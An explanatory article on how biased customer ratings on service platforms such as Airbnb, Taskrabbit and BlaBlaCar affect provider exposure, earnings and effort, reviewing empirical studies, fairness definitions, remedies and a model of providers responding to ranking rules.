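# User experience and fairness between groups of providers when ratings are biased

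## Ratings, rankings and fairness between groups of providers

Online service platforms connect customers with people or businesses that offer services, such as rides on Uber, lodging on Airbnb and household jobs on Taskrabbit. After each job, the customer, or *user*, can rate the person or business that did the work, the *provider*. The platform's *recommender*, the algorithm that decides which providers the next user sees and in what order, uses these ratings, so a provider's income depends partly on them. If users rate one group of providers lower for equally good work, that group gets fewer jobs, and any correction the platform makes may change the service that users get.

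Suppose two invented cleaners, Dora and Mina, do equally good work. Users always give Dora five stars. Mina belongs to a group that some users look down on, and 15% of users who get a good clean from her give her three stars instead of five. Dora's average is therefore 5.0 and Mina's is 4.7. The *rating bias*, ε, is the chance that a user reports Mina's good work as bad, here 15%. Mina's group is called the *marginalised group* and Dora's the *dominant group*, and here these names refer only to whose ratings the bias lowers. Researchers have measured rating gaps between groups on real platforms.

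The rating then affects the rank. Airbnb tells its hosts that a listing's quality heavily influences its place in the search results, and that guest reviews help determine quality. Rank affects bookings, since a user has to see a cleaner before hiring her. Taskrabbit tells its workers that its data show a "very clear correlation" between search rank and the number of job invitations, though part of that correlation may exist because clients would have picked the high-ranking workers anyway. Airbnb's *Why reviews matter* (2025) says that better ratings can lead to more bookings and higher earnings. All of these statements are company advice to providers.

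A small difference in score can lead to a large difference in *exposure*, meaning how often users see a provider. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates this with six job applicants. The three men have a 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 chance of suiting an employer, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so sorting by score puts all the men on top. The paper estimates exposure from position in the list, using a standard weighting from research on search engines, 1/log(1 + *j*) for position *j*. With logarithms to base 2, the top place counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the sixth as 0.36. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less (the paper's text gives 30%, but its formula gives the larger figure). The average gap in score was 0.03, but a gap of 0.001 would have produced the same exposure, because sorting uses only the order of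 the scores and ignores the distances between them.

If the list instead has six equally good cleaners, three like Dora and three like Mina, the result is the same 45% gap, this time with no difference in quality behind it. Singh and Joachims mention in a footnote that the men's tiny lead might come from a few biased employers, which is the case that matters for ratings, but they set it aside.

### Why platforms need ratings at all

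A platform could avoid the problem by dropping ratings, but it would then have trouble keeping the work good. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, describe these markets as made up of short, often one-off dealings between strangers. A user who will never hire the same cleaner again cannot punish a poor job by staying away. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) gives the example of a barber who is paid for the shave in any case, and so does better by rushing it and fitting in more customers. Economists call this *moral hazard*: the provider gains by putting in less effort, and the user cannot check that effort before paying. A public rating gives the barber a reason to take care, because a sloppy shave then loses him future clients.

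*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) turns this reasoning into a model. A buyer gains *r*, which is between 0 and 1, from a good seller and loses 1 to a bad one. A good seller earns *r* from a sale and a bad seller earns 1, before the platform takes its commission. Without reputations, cheating earns more, so buyers expect it and nobody trades. Now suppose the platform labels good sellers "good" with probability α and bad sellers "good" with a lower probability β, and that over time sellers copy whichever type earns more.

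If nearly all sellers are good, buyers ignore the labels and cheats prosper. If too few are good, buyers refuse anyone with a "bad" label and good sellers pull ahead, as long as the labels are accurate enough and the commission leaves good sellers a margin. The share of good sellers, ξ, settles at the point where a buyer who sees a "bad" label is indifferent between buying and walking away. There the expected gain from a mislabelled good seller equals the expected loss from a correctly labelled bad one:

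$$\xi(1-\alpha)\,r=(1-\xi)(1-\beta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \xi=\frac{1-\beta}{r(1-\alpha)+(1-\beta)}.$$

With *r* = 0.85 and β = 0.2, reducing α from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the share of good sellers from 90% to 76%. Rating bias lowers α for one group, here Mina's, whose good work earns a good report with probability 1 − ε. The model has no groups, so it cannot predict how she would respond. But it suggests that users also benefit when her ratings are accurate, since misreporting good work weakens the incentive to do it.

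Field evidence indicates that feedback changes behaviour. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2025), in *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, used data from drivers' phones as an objective measure of how well they drove. The data covered about 6.9 million Uber rides near downtown Chicago in early 2017, according to Stanford University's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025). Riders gave higher ratings to safer trips. Drivers whom Uber warned about low ratings then handled their phones less, held a steadier speed and took more efficient routes, and they kept driving better after Uber told them they were no longer at risk of removal. Because Uber warned only drivers with low ratings, not a random sample, some may have improved simply because a bad spell had ended. The team also ran a randomised experiment, in which drivers who got a detailed record of their own trips improved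 more than a control group, and the worst drivers improved most. The experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it tested information about driving rather than ratings.

### Whose interests, and fairness to whom

Users want the job done well, providers want bookings, and the platform wants revenue. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, the platform's revenue rises, up to a point, when some bad sellers pass for good ones, because it also collects commission on their sales. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) also counts non-users among the people a recommender should serve. However, biased ratings mainly create conflict between the interests of users and providers.

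For decades, designers of search systems considered only the user. Their rule was to rank items by the probability that the user would find them relevant, which serves the user best on most common measures. Singh and Joachims point out that this rule dates from when the items were books in a library. A low ranking does not harm a book, but a cleaner who is ranked low may lose income she needs for rent.

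Fairness to providers can mean fairness to individuals or to groups. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) defines individual fairness as similar outcomes for similar individuals, and group fairness as similar outcomes for different demographic groups. The two seem like they could conflict. For example, if the platform moves Mina up to share the top place with Dora, Dora can object that her 5.0 rating is higher than Mina's 4.7.

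Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argued that such conflicts mostly come from unstated assumptions about what caused the gap between groups. In his example, a college admissions committee concludes that hardship lowers one group's entrance test scores by an average of 100 points. An applicant from that group with 1500 points is then *similar* to an applicant from the other group with 1600, and individual fairness itself requires the same decision for both. If the committee instead attributes the gap to the applicants' own choices, this argument for adjusting the scores no longer holds. Likewise, if bias explains the missing 0.3 stars, the cleaners Dora and Mina are similar individuals and both kinds of fairness require the same correction. Dora's objection has merit if Mina does clean less well.

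Groups are still needed, because any single three-star review of Mina might be deserved, and the bias shows up only across many reviews of many providers. Smit and Santos therefore measure fairness between groups, which they consider the most effective way to examine how characteristics such as race or gender affect individuals. But group averages hide differences between individuals. Singh and Joachims note that after they equalised two groups, candidates within one group still faced the same steep drop in exposure from one place in the ranking to the next.

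### Three meanings of group fairness

*Equal treatment* means that the ranking rule ignores group membership and applies the same formula to everyone's score. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) connects this with a narrow reading of equal opportunity, which researchers on algorithms often call fairness through blindness.

*Exposure in proportion to quality* means that a group whose work is on average 10% better gets 10% more exposure per provider. Singh and Joachims express it as a condition on averages: exposure divided by quality must be the same for both groups. (They label it "disparate treatment", which has a different meaning in law.)

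*Equal average outcomes*, or demographic parity, means that each group gets the same outcome on average, whatever its scores. The outcome may be exposure, as in one of Singh and Joachims's conditions, or earnings, as in Smit and Santos's model.

Only one cleaner can be at the top of a list, so a platform that wants to divide exposure among cleaners has to vary the order from user to user. Singh and Joachims calculate the probabilities of placing each candidate in each position that serve users best while meeting the chosen condition. The system then draws a random ranking for each user using those probabilities.

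The definitions differ widely, as the six cleaners illustrate. All six do good work every time, so their *true quality*, what they would deliver, is equal. In this example, their *observed score*, the number that the ranking uses, is the share of jobs that users report as good, which is 1.00 for Dora's group and 0.85 for Mina's.

| How the platform allocates exposure | Average exposure, Dora's group | Average exposure, Mina's group |
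|---|---|---|
| Sort everyone by observed score | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| In proportion to observed score | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| In proportion to true quality | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Equal average exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Sorting applies the same rule to every provider, but it produces the largest gap. Nobody programmed a preference for Dora's group. The reports were already biased, and the formula magnified that bias. Proportional exposure shrinks the gap without closing it, because the platform can only make exposure proportional to the biased score. The size of the remaining gap also depends on the scale. With average stars of 5.0 and 4.7, the figures would be 0.57 and 0.53. Singh and Joachims assume in their examples that the platform knows true quality, but acknowledge that in practice it works with estimates that may be biased.

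People can defend equal treatment as judging everyone by one standard only if the score measures the same thing for everyone. Here it doesn't, because a 4.7 from Mina's users represents the same work as a 5.0 from Dora's. Zehlike and colleagues report a similar argument about college entrance tests. If a test overestimates students who can afford coaching and underestimates the rest, it already violates the principle that only relevant qualifications should count, even though every paper is marked the same way.

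Requiring equal outcomes has a weakness too, because it takes no account of quality. In Singh and Joachims's example, giving men and women equal average exposure lowered the ranking's quality for employers by about 0.4% on a standard measure, since the applicants were nearly equal. But if the women's chances of suiting an employer had been 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the condition would have produced the same ranking, with an unsuitable candidate in roughly every second place.

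What a platform should do therefore depends largely on why the groups' scores differ, which the scores alone cannot show. Zehlike and colleagues describe two opposite assumptions, taken from earlier work by Friedler and others. "What you see is what you get" assumes that observed scores closely track true quality. "We are all equal" assumes that any difference between groups comes from how they were measured. If a platform wrongly makes the first assumption, Mina loses work. If it wrongly makes the second, Dora loses bookings and users get worse cleaning.

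### How to read a Pareto front

To serve both users and providers, a platform has to judge each design on two measures. Smit and Santos use *user experience* (UX), the share of providers who give high-effort service, and the *demographic parity ratio* (DPR), the worse-off group's average earnings divided by the better-off group's, so that 1 means equality. Parity alone would be a poor guide, because a platform that ignored ratings and listed cleaners at random would get a DPR of 1 but give them no reason to clean well.

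Suppose a platform compares four designs, all of which ignore group membership. The numbers are invented.

| Design | UX | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| A: fill the list with well-rated providers | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B: reserve most places for them | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| C: reserve a few places for them | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D: reserve most places, but update ratings slowly | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Design B beats design D on both scores, so D is *dominated*, and a platform with these two goals has no reason to pick it, however it weighs them. None of A, B and C dominates another, because between any two of them, one has the higher UX and the other the higher DPR. A design is *Pareto optimal* if no other available design scores higher on both, and the set of such designs is the *Pareto front*. On a chart with UX on one axis and DPR on the other, A, B and C lie on the outer edge and D lies inside it.

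Moving along the edge from A to B gives up 0.04 of UX to gain 0.15 of DPR. Moving from B to C gives up another 0.11 of UX to gain only 0.05 of DPR. Whether either step is worthwhile is a value judgement about how much good service matters relative to equal earnings.

The front also depends on which designs the platform may use. A *group-aware ranking* is a rule that may take group membership into account, so it could reserve some places for well-rated cleaners from Mina's group. If such a design scored 0.96 on UX and 0.97 on DPR, it would dominate A, B and C, and the platform would not have to trade UX against DPR.

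When ratings understate one group's work and the platform must rank everyone by the same rule, how much worse must the user experience get to make earnings more equal? Does that loss disappear if the platform may favour the group that users rate unfairly?

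## Evidence on whether customer ratings are biased

Several studies have found that one group of providers gets lower ratings than another. It is harder to show why. If users report 85% of Mina's jobs as good, she may do every job well and lose 15% of her good reports to bias, or she may do 15% of her jobs badly and face no bias at all. Let *q* be the share of jobs that she does well, and suppose that users always report bad work as bad. The platform then observes only

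$$\text{share of jobs reported as good}=q\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

and many pairs of *q* and ε give the same 85%. Smit and Santos take ε as given in their model, but on a real platform someone has to estimate it, and that requires some independent information about *q*.

### Comparing providers who look alike on paper

The simplest way to test for bias is to compare the ratings of providers with similar records. For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected about 13,500 worker profiles in late 2015 from Taskrabbit and from Fiverr, a site for online jobs such as logo design. They asked people to label each worker's race and gender from the profile photo, because customers see the same photo. They used regression to compare workers who had, for example, completed similar numbers of tasks. On both sites, workers perceived as Black had worse ratings than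 similarly qualified workers perceived as White. Women also received fewer reviews than men on both sites, according to Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces*. On Taskrabbit, perceived race and gender correlated with a worker's place in the search results, although the group that ranked lower changed from city to city.

*Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Goel, Rutagarama and Faltings, 2020) found a similar pattern in 8,218 Airbnb listings in New York, using software to infer hosts' ethnicity from their photos. White hosts averaged 93.97 out of 100 and other hosts 92.62. About 90% of ratings were above 85, so this gap of 1.35 points is a fair part of the range in which most ratings fall. White hosts still scored 1.03 points higher after controls for price, size, number of reviews and whether the neighbourhood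 was mostly Black. *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025) found that female freelancers were 51.2% more likely than men to get a rating below five stars, although a separate analysis of the hiring stage found that women were slightly more likely to be selected.

None of these comparisons includes a measure of the service itself. The number of bedrooms in a flat, for example, doesn't measure how clean it was. Hannák and colleagues acknowledged that they could not investigate causes with their data. They also didn't know where customers lived, so a habit of hiring someone from the same town could be mistaken for a racial preference.

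An experiment can separate bias from differences in quality by holding the work fixed. *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), did this on a large website where users evaluate one another's posts. The researchers assigned posts to accounts that differed in gender and past evaluations. Users discriminated against women when the accounts had no past evaluations, but favoured women's posts over men's after a run of positive evaluations.

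Researchers can also follow the same providers while users' attitudes change. In *The Evolution of Discrimination in Online Markets* (2026), Luca, Pronkina and Rossi studied Airbnb during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hostility towards Asian people rose. Hosts with distinctively Asian names lost 20% of their guests relative to hosts with distinctively White names. A sudden decline in the quality of their flats is an unlikely explanation. But the study measured bookings, so it is evidence of bias in whom users choose rather than in how they rate. A platform with a direct record of the service, such as the phone data on how Uber's drivers drove, could compare the ratings of equally good jobs.

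### From five stars to thumbs up or down

The best field evidence of bias in the ratings themselves comes from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada that suddenly changed its rating scale. Botelho, Jun and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in 2025 and describe it in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. The data covered 100,759 completed jobs, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, and 69,971 of them had a customer rating.

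Under the original five-star scale, non-White workers averaged 4.72 stars and White workers 4.79. Most of that difference was near the top of the scale. About 85% of customers gave five stars, and White workers were 3.5 or 3.9 percentage points more likely to get them (Rice Business gives both figures). The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned. So a rating gap of about 1.5% accompanied a pay gap of 9%. For the six cleaners, a small gap in scores similarly became a large gap in exposure.

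The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down without announcing it, so workers had no reason to change how they worked and customers had no chance to prepare. After the switch, Botelho and colleagues no longer observed a racial gap in ratings or income. Rice Business specifies that the gap disappeared for new workers, who had no history of star ratings. It reports that 95.9% of ratings for White workers and 95.4% for non-White workers were positive, and a research brief by Carmina Ravanera says these figures come from the platform's data after the switch.

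The disappearance of the gap under a thumbs scale does not by itself prove that bias caused the gap. Suppose a customer privately marks each job out of 100, gives five stars from 90 upwards and a thumbs up from 50 upwards, and takes off three marks when the worker is not White. A job worth 91 drops to four stars but still gets a thumbs up. Only a job worth 50, 51 or 52 would lose the thumbs up, and few jobs are that poor. But a thumbs scale would hide a real three-mark difference in service in the same way, so the gap would also have disappeared if non-White workers had done very slightly worse work.

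The follow-up experiments address this objection. Botelho and colleagues registered their plans in advance and asked people online to rate identical work by White or non-White workers, so a coarse scale could not be hiding a real difference in quality. With five stars, participants with what the researchers call modern racist beliefs, a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality, were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings. These beliefs had less effect when participants rated with thumbs up or down. In another condition, participants used five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Those with stronger modern racist beliefs then rated non-White workers more favourably than similar participants who had no such instruction. This result suggests that the number of options is only part of the explanation. A five-star scale prompts customers to judge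 *how* good the job was, a vague question that leaves more room for prejudice.

Together, the field data and the experiments are good evidence that bias lowered non-White workers' ratings on this platform. It is less certain how much of the 9% pay gap bias caused, because the experiments did not measure pay. The study also covered only male workers, and the researchers call for replication. If both groups worked equally well and any rating below five stars counts as a bad report, a gap of 3.5 to 3.9 points corresponds to an ε of roughly 4 to 5%. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the same calculation gives about 0.5%. Both are well below the 15% in Mina's invented case.

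Hannák and colleagues found lower ratings for workers perceived as Black on Taskrabbit, even though it already used thumbs up and down when they collected their data. They could not observe the service, so their result does not refute Botelho and colleagues' finding, but it is a reason for caution about extending that finding to other platforms.

### Expectations before the first rating

Users can also be biased before anyone has rated the provider. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied BlaBlaCar, a French service on which private drivers sell spare seats for long trips, 400 kilometres on average. Passengers see each driver's name, photo and rating before they book. BlaBlaCar listed drivers by departure time, so the differences between drivers could not have come from a ranking based on ratings. The data contain 557,031 observations of listings from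 July 2017 to March 2019. Lambin and Palikot classed drivers as minority if their names or photos suggested Arabic or African origin, and these drivers accounted for 14% of listings.

Among drivers with at most five reviews, minority drivers earned 11.6% less per listing than non-minority drivers who were similar in age, price, car value and other recorded traits. The gap was 8.2% among drivers with six to fifteen reviews and 3.3% among those with more than fifteen, where the difference in seats sold was no longer statistically significant. Lambin and Palikot describe the revenue gap as small and not significant beyond twenty reviews.

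This pattern does not appear to result from less successful minority drivers giving up, which could produce it without any learning. Minority newcomers did not leave at a higher rate than other newcomers, and minority drivers made up a similar share of the drivers with the fewest reviews (16.4% in the lowest tenth) and the most reviews (14.9% in the highest tenth).

A railway strike provided a better test of whether reviews caused the improvement. From April to June 2018, French rail workers struck on two days out of every five. Traffic on BlaBlaCar roughly tripled, and drivers who travelled on strike days sold about 50% more seats, so they collected reviews faster. Most BlaBlaCar drivers plan ahead and travel for their own reasons, so whether a trip fell on a strike day was largely a matter of luck. The share of minority drivers was almost the same on strike days (14.7%) and other days (14.8%).

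Lambin and Palikot compared how earnings changed from before to after the strike for drivers who had driven on a strike day and drivers who had driven only on other days. Among drivers with fifteen reviews or fewer, driving on a strike day raised later revenue by €2.86 per trip for minority drivers and €1.78 for others. It had no detectable effect for experienced drivers. This fits the idea that reviews help most when passengers know the least about a driver and have the most doubts. However, the difference between the two groups of newcomers is significant only at the 10% level. The design also measures the effect of driving during the strike rather than of one more review, so part of the gain may have come from drivers learning how to please passengers.

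#### How wrong were passengers' expectations?

The paper's most quoted comparison is between the quality passengers expected from new minority drivers, 3.06 out of 5, and the grade they then gave them, 4.92. Lambin and Palikot inferred the expected quality from bookings rather than by asking passengers.

The researchers estimated how much passengers' choices respond to a driver's rating and how much less often passengers choose a new minority driver with the same rating and price. In their model, one extra grade raises the attractiveness of a ride by 0.088, and being a new minority driver lowers it by 0.145, which is equivalent to losing 1.65 grades (0.145 / 0.088). New non-minority drivers had an average displayed grade of 4.71, and the researchers assumed that passengers judged them correctly. This implies that passengers expected a grade of 4.71 − 1.65 = 3.06 from new minority drivers.

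The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the whole penalty reflects beliefs about quality, although a passenger who just doesn't want to spend four hours in a car with a minority driver would make the same choice. That kind of dislike should not fade as reviews accumulate, though, and the penalty does. The calculation also divides by a small number, so small changes in the estimates can change the result considerably. When the researchers added fuel prices to their estimation, the two values became 0.140 and 0.108, which would put the expectation at about 3.4 instead of 3.06. Passengers do seem to have been far too pessimistic, but the estimate is not precise to two decimal places.

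#### What better ratings would change

In the model, a passenger combines an expectation about the driver's group with the driver's own reviews. If $\hat\mu$ is the expectation for the group and $\bar z$ is the average of *n* reviews, after allowing for the driver's effort, the passenger expects

$$\frac{\tau_g\,\hat\mu+n\,\tau_r\,\bar z}{\tau_g+n\,\tau_r}.$$

Here τ<sub>r</sub> is the precision of one review, meaning how closely it tracks the driver's real quality, and τ<sub>g</sub> measures how alike drivers in the group are. For minority drivers, the estimates are 2.74 for τ<sub>r</sub> and 18.86 for τ<sub>g</sub>. The first review therefore gets 12.7% of the weight, and the prejudice about the group gets the other 87.3%. After twenty reviews, the driver's reviews together get about 74%.

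Lambin and Palikot used the model to simulate how changes in expectations and in the precision of ratings would affect the profit a new driver can expect over a career on the platform. In the estimated model, this profit was €280.83 for non-minority drivers and €248.15 for minority drivers.

| Simulated situation | Profit gap at entry | Change in new minority drivers' effort |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated (precision 2.74) | €32.67 | – |
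| Passengers start with correct expectations | €16.88 | +4.6% |
| Reviews never correct the expectations | €49.05 | −5.4% |
| More precise ratings (precision 9) | €26.01 | +79% |
| Less precise ratings (precision 1) | €39.08 | −52% |

With a precision of 9, the first review would get a weight of 32% instead of 12.7%. False expectations would fade sooner, and a new driver would gain much more from a good first trip. But more precise ratings remove only a fifth of the gap, while correct expectations remove about half. The burden of correcting false expectations also falls on minority drivers. In the estimated model, they start with prices 7.2% below the level that would maximise immediate profit, compared with 4.7% for other drivers, and put in 22% more effort.

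However, Lambin and Palikot assume in their model that the ratings are fair. Among experienced drivers, minority drivers average 4.10 and others 4.21. They treat this difference of about 0.11 grades as a real difference in quality, which explains the €16.88 that remains when expectations are correct. But the gap that Botelho and colleagues traced to biased customers was only 0.07 stars. If some passengers mark minority drivers down even slightly, part of what the model counts as lower quality is bias. The BlaBlaCar data are therefore good evidence that expectations were wrong, but they provide little evidence about whether the ratings were fair.

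### When a good reputation comes too slowly

Reviews can also fail to close a gap in bookings that begins with customers' expectations. *Evolution of Discrimination on Online Platforms*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, followed teachers on an online education platform. In their first week, Black teachers received 30.2% fewer bookings than White teachers. Over twelve weeks the gap grew by 1,007%, from roughly 0.11 to 1.2 bookings per day based on the paper's estimates.

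Ratings played almost no part in this. According to the online appendix by Zhang and colleagues, students rated only 23% of completed classes, and 99.1% of the White teachers' ratings and 98.6% of the Black teachers' were five stars. When nearly everyone has a perfect score, students have to look for other signs of quality, such as the number of classes a teacher has taught, which the platform shows on the profile. But that number partly reflects past demand, so teachers whom new students avoid at the start end up with shorter records, which then put off more students.

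By week twelve, repeat bookings accounted for about three quarters of the growth in the gap. Students were also 3.7 percentage points less likely to rebook a Black teacher after a first class, although this difference did not grow over time. The near-identical star ratings therefore don't prove that students judged both groups alike. A less satisfied student could give five stars, or no rating, and not come back.

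As on BlaBlaCar, the initial gap could reflect differences that the researchers did not observe. They controlled for education, experience, interview scores and other characteristics, and calculated that unobserved factors could fully explain the gap only if they were more than six times as strongly related to bookings as all of these characteristics combined.

The gap between drivers on BlaBlaCar narrowed while the gap between teachers grew sharply, partly because the studies measured progress differently. Lambin and Palikot compared drivers with the same number of reviews, while Zhang and colleagues compared teachers after the same number of weeks. A minority driver with twenty reviews may do about as well as other drivers with twenty reviews but have taken longer to get them. BlaBlaCar's ratings also vary more. Only about 60% of an established driver's ratings are five stars, so passengers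 can learn something from a good record.

### Choosing a remedy

More reviews help only if the reviews are fair. When users start with mistaken expectations, each accurate review makes them rely less on those expectations. *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2020) reports a field experiment on Airbnb in which hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept guests with African American-sounding names. With one positive review on the guest's page, the difference was no longer statistically detectable. A platform with this problem could help newcomers get their first reviews sooner, as Lambin and Palikot suggest.

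When the error lies in the ratings, collecting more of them doesn't remove it. If 15% of Mina's good jobs are rated bad, her score will settle at 85% however many users rate her. The platform has to change how it collects or uses ratings. A platform may well have both problems, and the remedies can work against each other.

The choice of scale is one such case. A coarse scale gives customers less room to express a slight bias, but it also conveys less about the provider. BlaBlaCar has used both kinds. Until February 2014 it asked passengers only whether they would travel with the driver again, and it later moved to five grades. To compare the systems, Lambin and Palikot checked how well a single rating predicted the tone of the driver's next ten written reviews. A rating on the two-point scale explained 0.5% of the variation and a rating on the current five-point scale 3.7%. Both figures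 are low, partly because the tone of a review is itself a rough measure of quality, but the newer scale is clearly more informative. (The paper says that an older BlaBlaCar system motivated its simulation of much sharper ratings. Its own comparison gives no support for that, since both older systems were less informative than the current one.)

If BlaBlaCar went back to two options, it might remove a small bias in the ratings but slow the correction of a much larger error in expectations. On the home-services platform, where ratings affected pay directly, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale could well be better overall. Neither study measured both effects. Botelho and colleagues did not test how quickly customers' expectations adjusted, and Lambin and Palikot analysed the gap between groups only under the current five-point scale.

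Botelho and colleagues propose a compromise for platforms that need more detail. Platforms could ask several well-defined questions with only two possible answers each, such as whether the cleaner came on time and whether she finished the job. This could preserve information without asking users to decide between four and five stars for overall quality, though the researchers present it as an idea rather than a tested design. Their co-author Katherine DeCelles also suggests, in a Rotman Insights Hub article, that platforms audit ratings regularly and collect more detailed feedback that does not affect pay.

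#### Paying for honest ratings

Goel and colleagues would instead reward users for rating honestly. Nobody can check directly whether a user's report is true, so the platform compares it with the report of another, randomly chosen user of the same provider. If the two ratings match, the reward is

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{R}-1\right),$$

where *R* is how common that rating is among providers of the same group, and β sets the size of the payment. If they don't match, the user loses β. Agreement on a rare rating pays more than agreement on a common one, so users can't profit by giving everybody five stars. The platform sets β higher for the disadvantaged group, which also gives users a reason to look for good providers there.

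The formula has to take group membership into account. Suppose that 80% of ratings are good for providers in the disadvantaged group and 90% for other providers, and that a user who has just had good service thinks another user would agree with probability 0.82 or 0.92 respectively. If each group has its own value of *R*, an honest good rating has a positive expected reward in both groups. If both groups share a value of 0.85, the expected reward is about 0.082β for other providers but −0.035β for those in the disadvantaged group, so the scheme would penalize honest good ratings of the providers it is supposed to help.

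Under the scheme, rating honestly is a user's best strategy only if other users are honest too. If most of Mina's users mark her down, a user who expects this may do better by marking her down as well. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that platforms may also be reluctant to pay for reviews.

#### Correcting the scores afterwards

Their alternative leaves users alone and adjusts the scores. It finds the new scores closest to the old ones, measured by the average squared change, that keep the covariance between score and group below a chosen limit. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, so a limit near zero means that the groups have nearly equal average scores. On the New York Airbnb data, the correction reduced the covariance from 0.228 to 0.00001. The link between ethnicity and rating was no longer statistically significant, while the links with price, size and the other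 recorded features stayed the same.

Regressions run before and after the correction show that it added about 0.75 points to every non-White host's score and subtracted about 0.33 points from every White host's. This follows the "we are all equal" assumption by treating the entire gap as bias. The correction also gives non-White hosts the same bonus whether or not their guests rated them fairly. Goel and colleagues would have preferred to estimate each user's bias and discount that user's ratings, but most users rate too few providers for that. The correction changes only the overall score, so future guests can still read the original biased reviews.

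A platform could set a higher limit on the covariance to correct only part of the gap, but it would have to tell *q* from ε to choose that limit. Smit and Santos therefore assume that some bias will remain in the ratings, and ask what a platform can still achieve through the list of providers it shows users.

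## A model of providers who respond to how they are ranked

When a platform changes its list of providers, it changes who gets work and how much a good rating is worth, and therefore how hard providers will try to get one. Singh and Joachims treated each candidate's quality as fixed, whereas Smit and Santos let it respond to the ranking. Smit and Santos published their model in the proceedings of AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems.

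The model comes from research on *indirect reciprocity*, in which people treat strangers well because it earns them a good reputation with others. An earlier model, in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), had two groups whose members could help one another at some loss to themselves. The rules for awarding a good reputation could be stricter when helper and recipient came from different groups. The minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority refused to help, but the majority could keep cooperating without the minority. Agents in that model met at random, while the 2026 model adds the algorithm that decides whom a user meets on a platform.

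### From the list to the rating

Each time a user looks for a provider, the platform recommends a list, the user picks someone from it, that provider does the job, and the user reports how it went.

The list has *k* places. The platform reserves *k*<sub>G</sub> of them for well-rated providers, and *k*<sub>M</sub> of those for well-rated providers from the marginalised group. It fills the remaining places at random from everyone who is left, whatever their rating. For example, with *k* = 10, *k*<sub>G</sub> = 5 and *k*<sub>M</sub> = 2, the platform picks two well-rated marginalised providers, then three more well-rated providers, then five at random from everyone left. More than five of the ten may be well rated, because the random picks can include well-rated providers. If too few providers have a good rating to fill the reserved places, the platform fills the spare ones at random as well.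 Equal treatment means setting *k*<sub>M</sub> to 0, as Smit and Santos do in their first experiments.

The order of the list has no effect in the model. Smit and Santos acknowledge that people mostly choose from the first few results, but they represent this with a shorter list, so *k* = 3 for users who look at only three results.

The user sees ratings but not group membership. Each well-rated provider on the list has a weight of 1 and each badly rated provider a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is the *rating sensitivity*. The user picks one provider at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose seven of the ten providers are well rated and γ is 0.6. The weights add up to 7 + 3 × 0.4 = 8.2, so each well-rated provider has about a 12% chance of getting the job and each badly rated one about a 5% chance. If γ were 0, all ten would have a 10% chance, and if it were 1, the badly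 rated providers would have no chance.

The provider then does the job with high or low effort. For a host, high effort might mean cleaning the flat properly and answering messages promptly.

Finally, the user reports on the job, and the report replaces the provider's previous rating. Low effort always leads to a bad rating, and high effort by a dominant provider always leads to a good one. High effort by a marginalised provider leads to a good rating only with probability 1 − ε. Users could not see the provider's group when choosing, but they can be biased when rating because by then they have usually met or talked to the provider.

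### When effort pays

A job brings in *b* = 1.2, and high effort costs the provider *c* = 1. A provider therefore keeps 0.2 per job with high effort and the full 1.2 with low effort. Smit and Santos chose these numbers to represent a market with tight margins. A provider's expected earnings are the payoff from one job multiplied by the chance of getting it, so high effort earns more only if a good rating brings in many more jobs.

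Smit and Santos calculate these chances numerically, averaging over the ratings that providers might have. A simpler rule, which is not in their paper, explains most of what happens. Let *p*<sub>G</sub> be the chance that a user picks a particular well-rated provider, *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance for a badly rated one, and *R* = *p*<sub>G</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>. The simplification is to treat *R* as a single number that no provider can change alone. High effort then pays for a dominant provider when

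$$(b-c)\,p_G\ \ge\ b\,p_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\ \ge\ \frac{b}{b-c}=6.$$

A marginalised provider who works hard has a good rating only with probability 1 − ε, so the condition becomes

$$(b-c)\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_G+\varepsilon\,p_B\big]\ \ge\ b\,p_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\ \ge\ \frac{6-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

*R* must be at least 8.14 when ε = 0.3, 6.88 with the 15% bias in Mina's invented case, and about 6.2 to 6.3 with the 4 to 5% bias estimated from star ratings on the home-services platform. The margin has a much larger effect. If a job brought in 2 instead of 1.2, the dominant group's threshold would drop from 6 to 2, and the marginalised group's threshold at ε = 0.3 would drop from 8.14 to 2.4.

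When *R* falls between the two thresholds, Dora gains from making an effort but Mina does not, although they are equally able and effort costs them the same. If Mina responds by cutting corners, her work becomes worse than Dora's. Anyone who then compared their cleaning would find a real difference in quality and might conclude that the ratings had been fair all along.

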